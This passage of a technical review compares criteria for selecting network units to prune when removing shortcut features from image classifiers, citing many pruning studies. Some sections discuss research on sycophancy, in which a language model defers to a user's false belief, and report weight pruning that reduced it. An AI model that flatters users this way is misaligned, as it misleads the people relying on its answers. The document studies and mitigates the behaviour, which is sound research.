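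Whether the units that detect a feature also drive the prediction depends on layer depth as well. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, activations represent the class more clearly, but the most active features no longer drive the classification and can work against it. In the Gemma-2 language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores sparse autoencoder latents separately on what activates them and on how they affect the output. The first score is high mostly in early layers and the second in later ones, so a latent that is easy to identify by its inputs may not be a good one to intervene on.

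These experiments support using detection to shortlist units for pruning, but not to rank them. Units chosen by what they respond to did better than random ones in the church generator and the Birman classifier, and describable units mattered somewhat more than others in the aerial network. None of the studies shows that the strongest detector is the unit the network uses most, and the church experiment suggests that it often isn't.

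If inserting a patch never changes a unit's activation, the unit cannot pass on any information about the patch, and replacing its activation with its clean value changes nothing. A unit must therefore respond to the artifact to carry the shortcut, but a response alone does not show that it does. This reasoning applies to activation differences measured on pairs of images with and without the inserted patch, but not to mask overlap, because a unit can respond to the patch while its activation map is high somewhere else. None of these studies measured an artifact effect, so their results do not show how many of the units that respond to an artifact a typical shortcut would use.

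## Comparisons of the criteria with one another

The most direct comparison would rank the units of one classifier by mean activation difference, mask overlap and attribution, then check each ranking against the measured effects of removing each unit. Published comparisons tend to cover only part of this. Molchanov and colleagues compared gradient scores and mean activation with the measured effects of removal, and Zhou and colleagues did the same for IoU and class selectivity, but neither study involved an artifact. More recent work compares some of the criteria on related tasks, such as naming what a unit detects.

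### Accuracy at naming what a unit detects

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit, including mean activation difference, correlation and IoU. Each score combines the unit's activation on every input with a label for whether the input shows the concept. IoU here measures the overlap between the images that activate the unit most and the images that show the concept, not between areas of pixels, so the comparison doesn't test whether it helps to know where in an image a unit responds.

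The first test starts with a unit and a concept that fits it, then makes the labels worse in two ways. Removing half of the positive labels at random imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Adding positive labels to random inputs until their number doubles imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted the units for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over eight settings with image and language models.

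The second test used units whose concept was known in advance. Most were output neurons, whose concept is the class or word they predict. Every possible pair of unit and concept was scored, and all the pairs were ranked by score in one list. The ranking was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 if the order is random.

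| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels doubled | Result on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Share of the unit's top images that show the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Share of concept images among the unit's top images | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |

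Oikarinen and colleagues recommend against relying on any score that falls for fewer than 90% of units in either version of the first test, which rules out the mean activation difference. In two of the eight settings, they had to choose the matching concept for hidden units themselves and chose the one with the highest IoU, which favors IoU. Without those settings, IoU's figure for missing labels drops only to 91.5%.

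### Why rare concepts cause trouble

The mean activation difference fails the test mainly when few inputs show the concept. Suppose a unit outputs 1 whenever the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the concept appears in a share γ of all images. After half of the labels disappear, the images that still have a label average 1, as before. The other images now include the unlabelled half of the concept images, so their average rises from 0 to

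(γ/2) / (1 − γ/2) = γ / (2 − γ)

The mean activation difference falls by this amount, which is tiny if γ is small. Correlation falls much further, because it also depends on the share of images with a label, and that share has halved. These are the scores of the perfect detector after half of the labels disappear, where each was 1 before:

| Share of images with the concept | Mean activation difference | Correlation | IoU |
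|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The results on real units follow this pattern. In the two settings that use a set of bird photographs, where each concept appears in at least 5% of the images, the mean activation difference fell for 95% and 96% of units. In the other six settings, it fell for 45% to 50% of units, as expected if removing labels changed the score only through sampling noise, which raises it as often as it lowers it.

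Artifacts can be common in training data. Patches appear in 41% of the ISIC training images, and water backgrounds in about a quarter of those in Waterbirds.

### Many concepts for one unit, or many units for one artifact

More fundamentally, these results are weak evidence about pruning because Oikarinen and colleagues compare many concepts for each unit, whereas someone repairing a classifier compares many units for one artifact. In a repair, every unit is scored against the same labels, so errors in the labels affect all the scores together.

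For example, suppose someone labels the ISIC training images and misses half of the patches at random. About 26% of the supposedly clean images then contain a patch. If f is that share, and a unit averages m₁ with a patch and m₀ without one, its average on the supposedly clean images is fm₁ + (1 − f)m₀. The measured difference becomes

Δ′ = m₁ − fm₁ − (1 − f)m₀ = (1 − f)Δ

Every unit's Δ shrinks by the same 26%, so the order stays the same apart from sampling noise. In practice, people probably miss faint patches more often than obvious ones, which could change the order. When few images contain the artifact, Δ itself hardly changes. Oikarinen and colleagues make a similar point about scores that are insensitive to missing labels. Such scores are desirable when the positive examples come from an image generator, because some of the ordinary images used for comparison will also show the concept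 without a label.

IoU and the two shares in the first table are another example. Oikarinen and colleagues mark the same number of top images for every unit, so all three scores rank the units identically when there is a single artifact. Yet only IoU passes the first test.

The test on known concepts is more relevant because it puts different units in the same list. But the low average for mean activation difference comes largely from two of the ten settings. In both, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 units for broad categories to the 1,000 output neurons of a vision transformer. The score for mean activation difference fell from 0.9994 to 0.19 with the true labels, and from 0.97 to 0.13 with labels from another model. Over the other eight settings, it averages 0.83, compared with 0.82 for IoU and 0.89 for correlation.

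The mean activation difference gives a nearly perfect score to many wrong pairs of unit and concept. Suppose a data set has 1,000 equally common classes, and a unit outputs 1 for any of five dog breeds and 0 otherwise. Paired with just one of those breeds, the unit has a mean activation difference of 0.996, almost as high as the 1 it gets for all five, but its correlation with that breed is only 0.45 and its IoU is 0.20. This matters less with a single artifact, because there are no other concepts to choose from. A unit that responds to coloured stickers of every kind would still score about as well as one that responds only to the patches, but that might not matter for removing the shortcut.

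Correlation's remaining advantage, 0.89 compared with 0.83, might be larger for hidden units. The units in this test are mostly outputs between 0 and 1, whereas hidden units differ in scale, so a raw difference favours those with large activations. Cosine similarity, which came second overall, is sensitive to constant shifts. Adding 1 to every activation reduced its result on one set of bird concepts from 0.90 to 0.04, even though the next layer could cancel this shift by adjusting its constants.

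*CoSy* rescales the mean activation difference without using correlation, dividing it by the standard deviation of the unit's activations on the comparison images. For output neurons of ResNet18, this score averaged 6.46 for generated images of the correct class and −0.11 for images of random classes. For pruning, it would strongly favour units that are almost inactive on clean images. That is useful if they respond clearly to the patch, but the score has no upper limit, so a unit whose activation rises from almost zero to 0.01 could rank first.

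None of these results concerns a unit's effect on the output. Oikarinen and colleagues say that this omission may be the most significant limitation of their framework, and that explaining the effect is as important as explaining what the unit responds to. What a unit responds to and how it affects the output can differ, as they did in the language model that Antverg and Belinkov studied.

### Finding units that a language model can do without

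Eswar and colleagues compared mean activation with attribution in five language models by zeroing the weight-matrix rows that each method ranked lowest. Each row produces one number, so it is roughly equivalent to a unit in a dense layer. The researchers scored the rows on 128 passages of text, ranked the rows from all layers in one list, zeroed a fixed share without retraining, and measured perplexity on other passages.

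Mean activation in this study is the average size of a row's output on ordinary text. It is not a difference between two sets of inputs, so the study does not test the mean activation difference. A unit that is equally active with and without a patch can have a high mean activation, but its Δ is zero.

The table gives perplexity (lower is better) after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. The last column uses the average of a row's ranks under relevance propagation and integrated gradients.

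| Model | Before zeroing | Mean activation | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Average of the two ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | about 66,000 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 188 million | 514 | 135 | 141 |

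The differences are very large, but even the models with the best figures were badly damaged. Pruning by mean activation left LLaMA-3.1-8B no better than a model that guesses evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which would have a perplexity of 128,000. Relevance propagation did better than integrated gradients on the two smallest models and worse on the other three.

Mean activation ranked units more reproducibly than integrated gradients or relevance propagation. The correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 passages was 0.994 for mean activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation.

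Mean activation sometimes outperformed attribution. On Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, while choosing the rows by integrated gradients raised it to 57 and by relevance propagation to 36. Mean activation easily identifies rows that hardly ever produce any output, and these are safe to remove. Pruning by mean activation began to damage the model at 15%, where perplexity reached 680, and the model collapsed at 20%.

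Pruning a shortcut removes units from the top of a ranking, where the methods look much more alike. Zeroing the highest-ranked 5% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity to 715,000 for mean activation, 653,000 for integrated gradients and 611,000 for relevance propagation. All three are well above the perplexity of guessing, so they show only that each set contains rows the model needs. The sets were also large, at nearly 69,000 rows each. Zeroing a few dozen rows might reveal differences between the methods, but random variation would be a problem, since two random sets of 5% gave perplexities of 101 and 5,647.

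### How much of the gap comes from choosing layers

A control in the same study changes how one should read these figures. For each attribution method, Eswar and colleagues kept the number of zeroed rows in every layer but chose the rows within each layer at random. On LLaMA-3.1-8B the results were:

| Rows zeroed (30%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random rows from all layers | 762,286 |
| Chosen by relevance propagation | 830 |
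| Random rows, same number per layer as relevance propagation | 459 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 98 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as integrated gradients | 1,301 |

Most of the improvement over random pruning comes from taking rows from the right layers. Within those layers, selecting rows by integrated gradients worked much better than selecting them at random. Relevance propagation did slightly worse than random selection, at least at this pruning share and on this model.

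This matters for classifiers because a search for patch units often stays within one layer, where being good at choosing layers gives a method no advantage. It may also explain part of mean activation's failure. Typical activation size varies between layers, so pruning from a merged list can remove most of a layer just because its outputs are small. Molchanov and colleagues found a much narrower gap between mean activation and gradient times activation when they compared units within layers of an image classifier.

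### Combining two rankings

Averaging the ranks from relevance propagation and integrated gradients gave the lowest perplexity on four of the five models and almost matched the best method on Gemma. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the two methods fail in different places, so a row that both rank low is more likely to be safe to remove.

They tested this by shuffling the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was 830 with relevance propagation alone, 98 with integrated gradients alone, 66 with the real average and 119 with the shuffled ranks. They conclude that averaging by itself does not produce the benefit. But averaging with shuffled ranks already removed most of the damage, which suggests that relevance propagation makes some very harmful mistakes at the bottom of its ranking and that almost any change to the order avoids some of them. The real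 ranks from integrated gradients account only for the further improvement from 119 to 66.

A stricter rule removes only the rows that both methods place in the bottom group. It gave 10.7 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 20.9 on Qwen3-8B, both close to the values for the undamaged models. The overlap of two lists is shorter than either list, so this comparison is fair only if the lists are lengthened until the same number of rows is removed. Another rule uses the rows that only relevance propagation ranks highly. It also beat the average, with 28 on LLaMA and 63 on Qwen. Disagreement between the methods seems to carry information too, which a simple average discards.

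The equivalent of the strict rule for a shortcut would be to prune only units that rank near the top on both contrastive attribution and the mean activation difference from inserted patches. This should reduce false alarms, but it would miss the units in earlier layers that contrastive attribution can find but the activation difference cannot.

### Gradients and weight size in a network with a shortcut

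*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing units in classifiers that rely on a shortcut. One uses the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's weights, computed separately for each group of images. The other uses the size of the weights. Neither quite matches any of the criteria for finding artifact units. The gradient score is related to attribution, but it leaves out the activation and the sign. Weight size is computed without images, so it gives the same ranking whatever the artifact is.

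They zeroed the highest-ranked convolutional units in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. With the gradient score, accuracy on the training images changed by up to 12.0 points in the two groups where the background is misleading, and by at most 2.2 points in the other two. The results for weight size were similar. The table shows the size of the change in percentage points:

| Units zeroed, by weight size | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
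|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before zeroing | 97.3% | 47.8% | 69.6% | 97.6% |
| Top 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Top 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Top 5 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Top 10 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Top 3, on test images | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the groups with misleading backgrounds, the training changes are losses. The selected units help the network classify the birds that the shortcut gets wrong, so pruning them would be the wrong repair. An unsigned score can't distinguish these units from those that carry the shortcut.

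You et al. interpret the units differently, as places where the network memorises unusual training images. The test results support this, since zeroing the top three units changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points in training but only 0.3 in testing. But the group has just 56 training images, so 10.7 points is six birds. The network also misclassifies many birds in these two groups, which suggests that more of them than in the other groups lie close to a margin of zero, where a small disturbance can change the answer.

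Zeroing random units would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in general. *The Silent Majority*, a set of slides by You, Dai and colleagues about the same work, reports a control that zeroes units outside the critical set, with almost no change in any group. The printed figures are hard to accept because they are identical whether 0.01% or 3% of the units are zeroed, and the change for waterbirds on land is 0.003%, although a single bird is 1.8% of that group.

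The gradient and weight-size scores select some of the same units. Many of the top 0.01% of units by gradient are also in the top 5% by weight size, and vice versa. This overlap helps explain why the two scores give similar results, but it doesn't show that they rank the units in the same order.

You and colleagues then used the units in a repair that is not pruning. They copied the network, zeroed the top 0.01% of units in the copy, and fine-tuned the full network so that its features for an image matched those of the copy for an altered version of the image. In ResNet-50, with roughly 27,000 convolutional channels, 0.01% is about three. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

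| Network and data set | Ordinary training | Units chosen by gradient | Units chosen by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 4.9 | 80.9 ± 4.4 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 ± 1.3 | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 55.6 ± 2.0 |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 5.5 | 76.5 ± 5.7 |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2 ± 1.6 | 56.7 ± 3.7 | 52.8 ± 1.3 |

Weight size did better on Waterbirds, and the gradient did better on CelebA. With ten runs each, the differences for ViT-Small are probably real, but those for ResNet-50 could be chance. The finished network keeps all its units, so the gains don't show what zeroing units would achieve. The paper also reports no version in which the copy loses random units, so the gains may not depend much on which units are chosen.

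The two scores did give different results when more of the copy's units were zeroed. With 10% zeroed, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% when weight size was used to choose the units and 0.04% when the gradient was used. Zeroing that many high-gradient units presumably ruined the copy, and the full network then learned to imitate it. If so, the gradient is the better guide to which units the network uses, even though the repair worked better with weight size on this data set.

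### Choosing latents of a sparse autoencoder

The same choice of score arises for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Eswar and colleagues point to studies of language models that compare activation difference with attribution patching for finding the latents behind refusals. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another input, so it is close to contrastive attribution on pairs of images with and without a patch. Evidence about refusals may not carry over to image classifiers, because a refusal is a behavior of the model rather than a feature of its input, as an artifact is.

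The criteria can disagree more when latents are sparse. In an invented example, 41% of a classifier's images have a patch, and two of its latents output either 1 or 0. One responds only to orange patches, which make up 10% of all patches. The other responds to bright colours and is active on 60% of patch images and 40% of clean ones. Both have a weight of d = 1 towards "benign", and the patch alone causes the differences in activation.

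| Measure | Orange-patch latent | Bright-colour latent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with the patch | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| IoU, counting images | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Attribution on patch images | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Contrastive attribution | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fall in artifact effect after zeroing | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fall in clean margin after zeroing | 0 | 0.40 |

Only correlation ranks the orange-patch latent first. The other scores rank the bright-colour latent above it, and zeroing the bright-colour latent removes more of the artifact effect. However, this reduces the margin on clean images by twice as much as it reduces the artifact effect, while zeroing the orange-patch latent does not reduce that margin. If the autoencoder has a separate latent for each patch colour, zeroing all of them would remove more of the shortcut than zeroing the bright-colour latent,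 without reducing the margin on clean images. Ranking by correlation is more likely to find these latents, provided each colour is common enough for its latent's correlation to exceed those that arise by chance.

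## From a ranking to a set of units to prune

Repairing the classifier requires deciding how many of the ranked units to remove and whether to skip any of them. The top k units, though the obvious choice, may not be the best set of k units to remove, even if every score correctly measures a unit's causal share.

### Why the top k can be the wrong set

Redundancy is one reason the highest-ranked units may not be the best set to prune. Suppose a later stage outputs max(a, b) + 0.3c, and the patch raises units a, b and c from 0 to 1, so the artifact effect is 1.3. Removing a or b alone changes nothing, so c ranks first with a share of 0.3. Removing the top two units, c and either a or b, lowers the effect by 0.3, while removing a and b lowers it by 1.0.

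Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, write out what a sum of single scores leaves out. For two components with scores s₁ and s₂,

effect of removing both = s₁ + s₂ + interaction

The interaction between two weights w and v is roughly w × v × H, where H is the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as the other changes. A set of 20 components has 190 pairs, and a list of individual scores includes none of their interaction terms.

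The top k units can be the wrong set to prune even in the last layer, where units do not interact. Suppose four units have shares of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −1.5, so the artifact effect is 3.0. Removing the top two leaves −0.5, so the patch now pushes predictions towards "malignant". Removing the units with shares of 2.0 and 1.0 leaves zero.

### Thresholds, shares and rescoring

A layer of 512 units has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, too many to test. The simplest alternative is a fixed threshold, such as the spurious score of 0.7 that Le and colleagues used. The number of pruned units then depends on the network, and a network without patch detectors loses none. But a threshold that suits one layer or data set may not suit another. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to recognise sycophancy, a language model's deference to a user's false belief. Its accuracy was 99.4% on familiar kinds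 of prompt but 50.8%, about chance, on prompts where users pushed back after an answer. On those prompts, the probe still ranked a sycophantic response above a non-sycophantic one 79% of the time, so the threshold had failed even though the ranking partly held.

Pruning a fixed share of units makes methods easy to compare, because each removes the same number. But it also removes units from a network that has no shortcut. The exact share may matter little when results plateau over a wide range of shares, as they did when Ahsan and colleagues muted latents.

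Another option is to try several cut-offs and keep the one that works best on validation images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes such a search. The researchers zeroed every latent in a layer whose mean activation difference exceeded a cut-off, which they varied from 0.000001 to 1. A strict rule chose the cut-off with the best overall and worst-group accuracy. A looser rule put the worst group first and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent, for the best layer:

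| Data set | Original | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (gender, with blond hair as the artifact) | 77.8 | 81.1 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 36.6 |

Both rules used the same scores, so the choice of rule accounts for the difference. Zeroing random latents changed worst-group accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which supports the ranking. However, picking the best layer by its test results inflates the figures somewhat. In one Waterbirds layer, zeroing the latents that the strict rule selected lowered worst-group accuracy on test images to 20.3%.

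The methods described so far score units once. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) contrasts this "one-shot" approach with iterative pruning, which recomputes importance at every step. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared the two for removing a quarter of a language model's layers. Rescoring usually worked better, but scoring once was marginally better on a few data sets.

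*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a much larger gap when cutting a network down to the few connections behind one behaviour. With 16 connections or fewer left, gradual cutting kept an accuracy of 0.965, compared with 0.450 for five large cuts and 0.026 for a single cut. Above 200 connections, five cuts did as well as gradual cutting. But the researchers retrained the network between cuts, which lets the behaviour move into the remaining connections. That would be a disadvantage when pruning a shortcut, because retraining on the original images could rebuild the shortcut in other units.

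### A search for detrimental neurons

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, rely on search more heavily. They wanted to remove neurons that carry mechanisms suited to one kind of data but harmful on another. For each task, they:

1. Pick ten examples at random from the training data.
2. Score every neuron by integrated gradients, scaling its weights from zero to their actual values and measuring the effect on the model's highest logit.
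3. Zero the top-scoring 5% of neurons in one layer, then 10%, and so on up to 40%, and repeat this for every layer.
4. Keep the layer and share that give the highest accuracy on the same ten examples.

Accuracy on separate test data rose in all 18 combinations of task and model below (in percent, before and after pruning):

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
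| Exam questions | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment, two classes | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| Sentiment, five classes | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| Yes/no questions | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Cause and effect | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

The integrated-gradients score finds influential neurons, not harmful ones. Ali and colleagues note that pruning the top-scoring neurons improves accuracy in some layers and reduces it in others. The accuracy check in step 4 is what separates the two cases, so the ten examples do as much of the selecting as the score does. (The scores need no labels, but this check does.)

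Ten examples are very few for choosing among 256 settings (32 layers times eight shares). A setting with a true accuracy of 75% gets all ten right 5.6% of the time. If the results were independent, about 14 of 256 such settings would do so by luck. The choices were still good in practice. On two-class sentiment with an older Llama model, pruning layer 10 raised the score on the ten examples from eight to ten, and the same layer had the lowest test error. On the yes/no questions, five different draws of ten examples averaged 82.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. This is probably because many settings work about equally well. Any share from 10% to 35% gave between 80.8% and 82.3%.

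The random control is less convincing. For Llama-3.1-8B, random pruning left accuracy on four of the six tasks unchanged to two decimal places. Zeroing even 5% of a layer's 14,336 neurons should change a few answers out of thousands, so the control may have removed fewer neurons. A fairer control would run the same search over layers and shares but rank the neurons randomly.

A search like this can make a shortcut worse if the validation images contain the same correlation as the training images. In the ISIC training set, patches appear only in images of benign lesions, so a search for the highest accuracy on similar images would tend to keep the patch detectors. To avoid this, either the validation set has to include malignant lesions with patches, or the search has to minimise the artifact effect instead of maximising accuracy.

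### Selecting with two scores

Instead of leaving all the protection of useful units to a search, one can build it into the selection. Each unit gets one score for the artifact and another for wanted behaviour, and units that rank high on the second are exempt from pruning. Shapira and colleagues apply the weight-level method of Orgad and colleagues in this way to sycophancy. Their procedure for each weight w is:

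1. Compute −w × (gradient of the loss), which estimates how much zeroing the weight would raise the loss on a response.
2. Average this over 512 sycophantic responses, keeping the sign. A high pruning score means that zeroing the weight should make such responses less likely.
3. Average its absolute value over 512 ordinary responses. This is the preservation score, which ignores the sign because a large change in either direction is unwelcome.
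4. In each weight matrix, exempt the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores.
5. Convert the pruning scores of the other weights to percentile ranks within their matrix, pool all the matrices, and zero the top 1,000 weights together.

On held-out questions with the original wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left the rate at 57.4%. Most other abilities changed little, but accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 77.6% to 74.4%.

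However, the model also became less responsive to correct information. When a reliable source gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, the shift in log-odds towards that answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86. Shapira and colleagues had left such cases out of the preservation set to test whether sycophancy and updating on reliable sources share weights. The preservation score protects only behaviour that its examples cover. Adding those cases might not have solved the problem, because about a third of the 1,000 weights also appeared when the researchers selected weights for updating on reliable sources. Exempting the shared weights would preserve more of the useful behaviour but also more of the sycophancy.

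In an image classifier, the pruning score could be each unit's contrastive attribution on pairs of images with and without an inserted patch. The preservation score could be the average absolute value of gradient times activation on clean images, computed separately for each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The share of units exempt from pruning would have to be far larger than 0.005%, which is less than one unit out of 512.

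The five units from the invented example show the trade-off. The contributions of A to E to the clean margin have sizes of 0.2, 0, 2.0, 3.0 and 1.2. Exempting the top two protects D and C, so the best candidates left are A and E:

| Units zeroed | Artifact effect | Clean margin | Margin with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| A and C (top two by causal share) | 0.8 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
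| A and E (C and D exempt) | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Exempting C leaves slightly more of the artifact effect but moves the clean margin by 1.0 instead of 2.2. The drawback is that the classifier still narrowly labels the typical malignant lesion with a patch as benign.

Percentile ranks within each matrix would work less well for choosing units, because pooling them selects about the same share from every matrix. If only the last layers carry the shortcut, this would remove units from early layers unnecessarily.

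### Human judgement and refitting

People can also choose the set directly, as in CRAYON-Pruning, a method from *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024). For each of the 2,048 units before the final layer of a ResNet50, the researchers cropped image patches from the three places that activated the unit most. Crowd workers judged whether each crop showed something relevant, such as a bird's body. The researchers zeroed the units whose crops were mostly irrelevant, then refitted the last layer.

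The Waterbirds units had only 2,060 distinct crops, so each worker's answer applied to about three units on average. Reusing answers saves effort, but one mistake can affect several units.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, except that the last row gives accuracy on images with shuffled backgrounds:

| Data set | Units pruned | Original | Whole network trained longer | Pruned and refitted |
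|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,034 | 28.4 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| CelebA (smiling, with hair colour as the artifact) | 1,871 | 32.6 | 37.8 | 69.5 |
| Nine ImageNet categories | 407 | 78.3 | 77.9 | 78.6 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the small gain in the last row to the number of classes, because a concept that is irrelevant to one class can be relevant to another.

The gains on the other two data sets combine pruning with refitting, and the paper doesn't report the effect of either alone. Training the whole network for longer lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it by about five points on CelebA, but this differs from refitting only the last layer. Refitting alone probably does little here, because the training images still contain the correlation. Consistent with this, CRAYON-Pruning gained little on Waterbirds unless people had judged most of the units. The paper also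 doesn't report a control run with random units zeroed, which would matter most for CelebA, where the method removed 91% of the layer.

Separating the effects of pruning and refitting requires results for the original classifier, pruning alone, refitting alone, and both together. Le and colleagues' ISIC experiment includes all four, and most of its gain in worst-group accuracy came from refitting. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives another reason to include refitting alone. In a vision transformer, fine-tuning without pruning changed accuracy on individual classes, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The additional change from pruning to 70% sparsity was about as large, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

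### What each criterion needs

| Criterion | Artifact labels | Masks | Gradients | Compute per image | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | Yes, or inserted pairs | No | No | One forward pass | Whether later layers use the unit |
| Mask overlap | Included in the masks | Yes | No | One forward pass | Use by later layers; responses away from the artifact |
| Attribution on artifact images | Yes | No | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Whether the contribution comes from the artifact or a core feature |
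| Contrastive attribution | Yes, or inserted pairs | No | Yes | One forward and one backward pass | Backup units with a gradient of zero |
| Human judgement of crops | No | No | No | One forward pass, plus people's time | Weaker responses; use by later layers |
| Removing each unit | Inserted pairs | No | No | One forward pass per unit | Backup units that matter only together |

The gradient rows assume the simple product of gradient and activation. Integrated gradients cost more but can find backup units.

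### A procedure

These methods work best in combination, with the cheap ones narrowing the choice and removal confirming it:

1. Insert the artifact into clean images of every class. Divide the resulting pairs into scoring pairs, selection pairs and test pairs.
2. On the scoring pairs, rank all units by mean activation difference and by contrastive attribution. Shortlist those near the top of either list, because the activation difference can catch backup units that attribution scores at zero.
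3. On the selection pairs, remove each shortlisted unit in turn. Record the artifact effect and the accuracy of every group.
4. Zero the unit that brings the artifact effect closest to zero without lowering any group's accuracy by more than a limit fixed in advance. Measure the others again and repeat.
5. If no single removal helps but the artifact effect is still large, try pairs. A shortlist of 50 has only 1,225 pairs.
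6. On the test pairs, report the artifact effect, the clean margin and the accuracy of every group. Compare them with the results of steps 3 to 5 on a random shortlist of the same size.

Some direct evidence supports starting with a score that is quick to compute. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compared a first-order score with the measured effect of removing each "expert", a large block of a language model, and found a correlation of 0.959. A second-order score was almost exact but took about 17 times as long to compute. The correlation may be lower for single units and for an artifact effect, so step 3 is necessary.

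Checking every group matters because a repair can go too far. When Hakemi and colleagues strengthened their edit on photographs of cats and dogs, the worst group changed from dogs to cats, and even stronger edits ruined the classifier. Worst-group accuracy can stay level while one group improves and another declines.

Small groups make this check unreliable. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for a group of 50 images and 1.4 points for a group of 821, the size of the malignant groups in Le and colleagues' ISIC test set. Comparing the same images before and after pruning reduces the noise, but enforcing a limit of a few points still requires hundreds of images per group.
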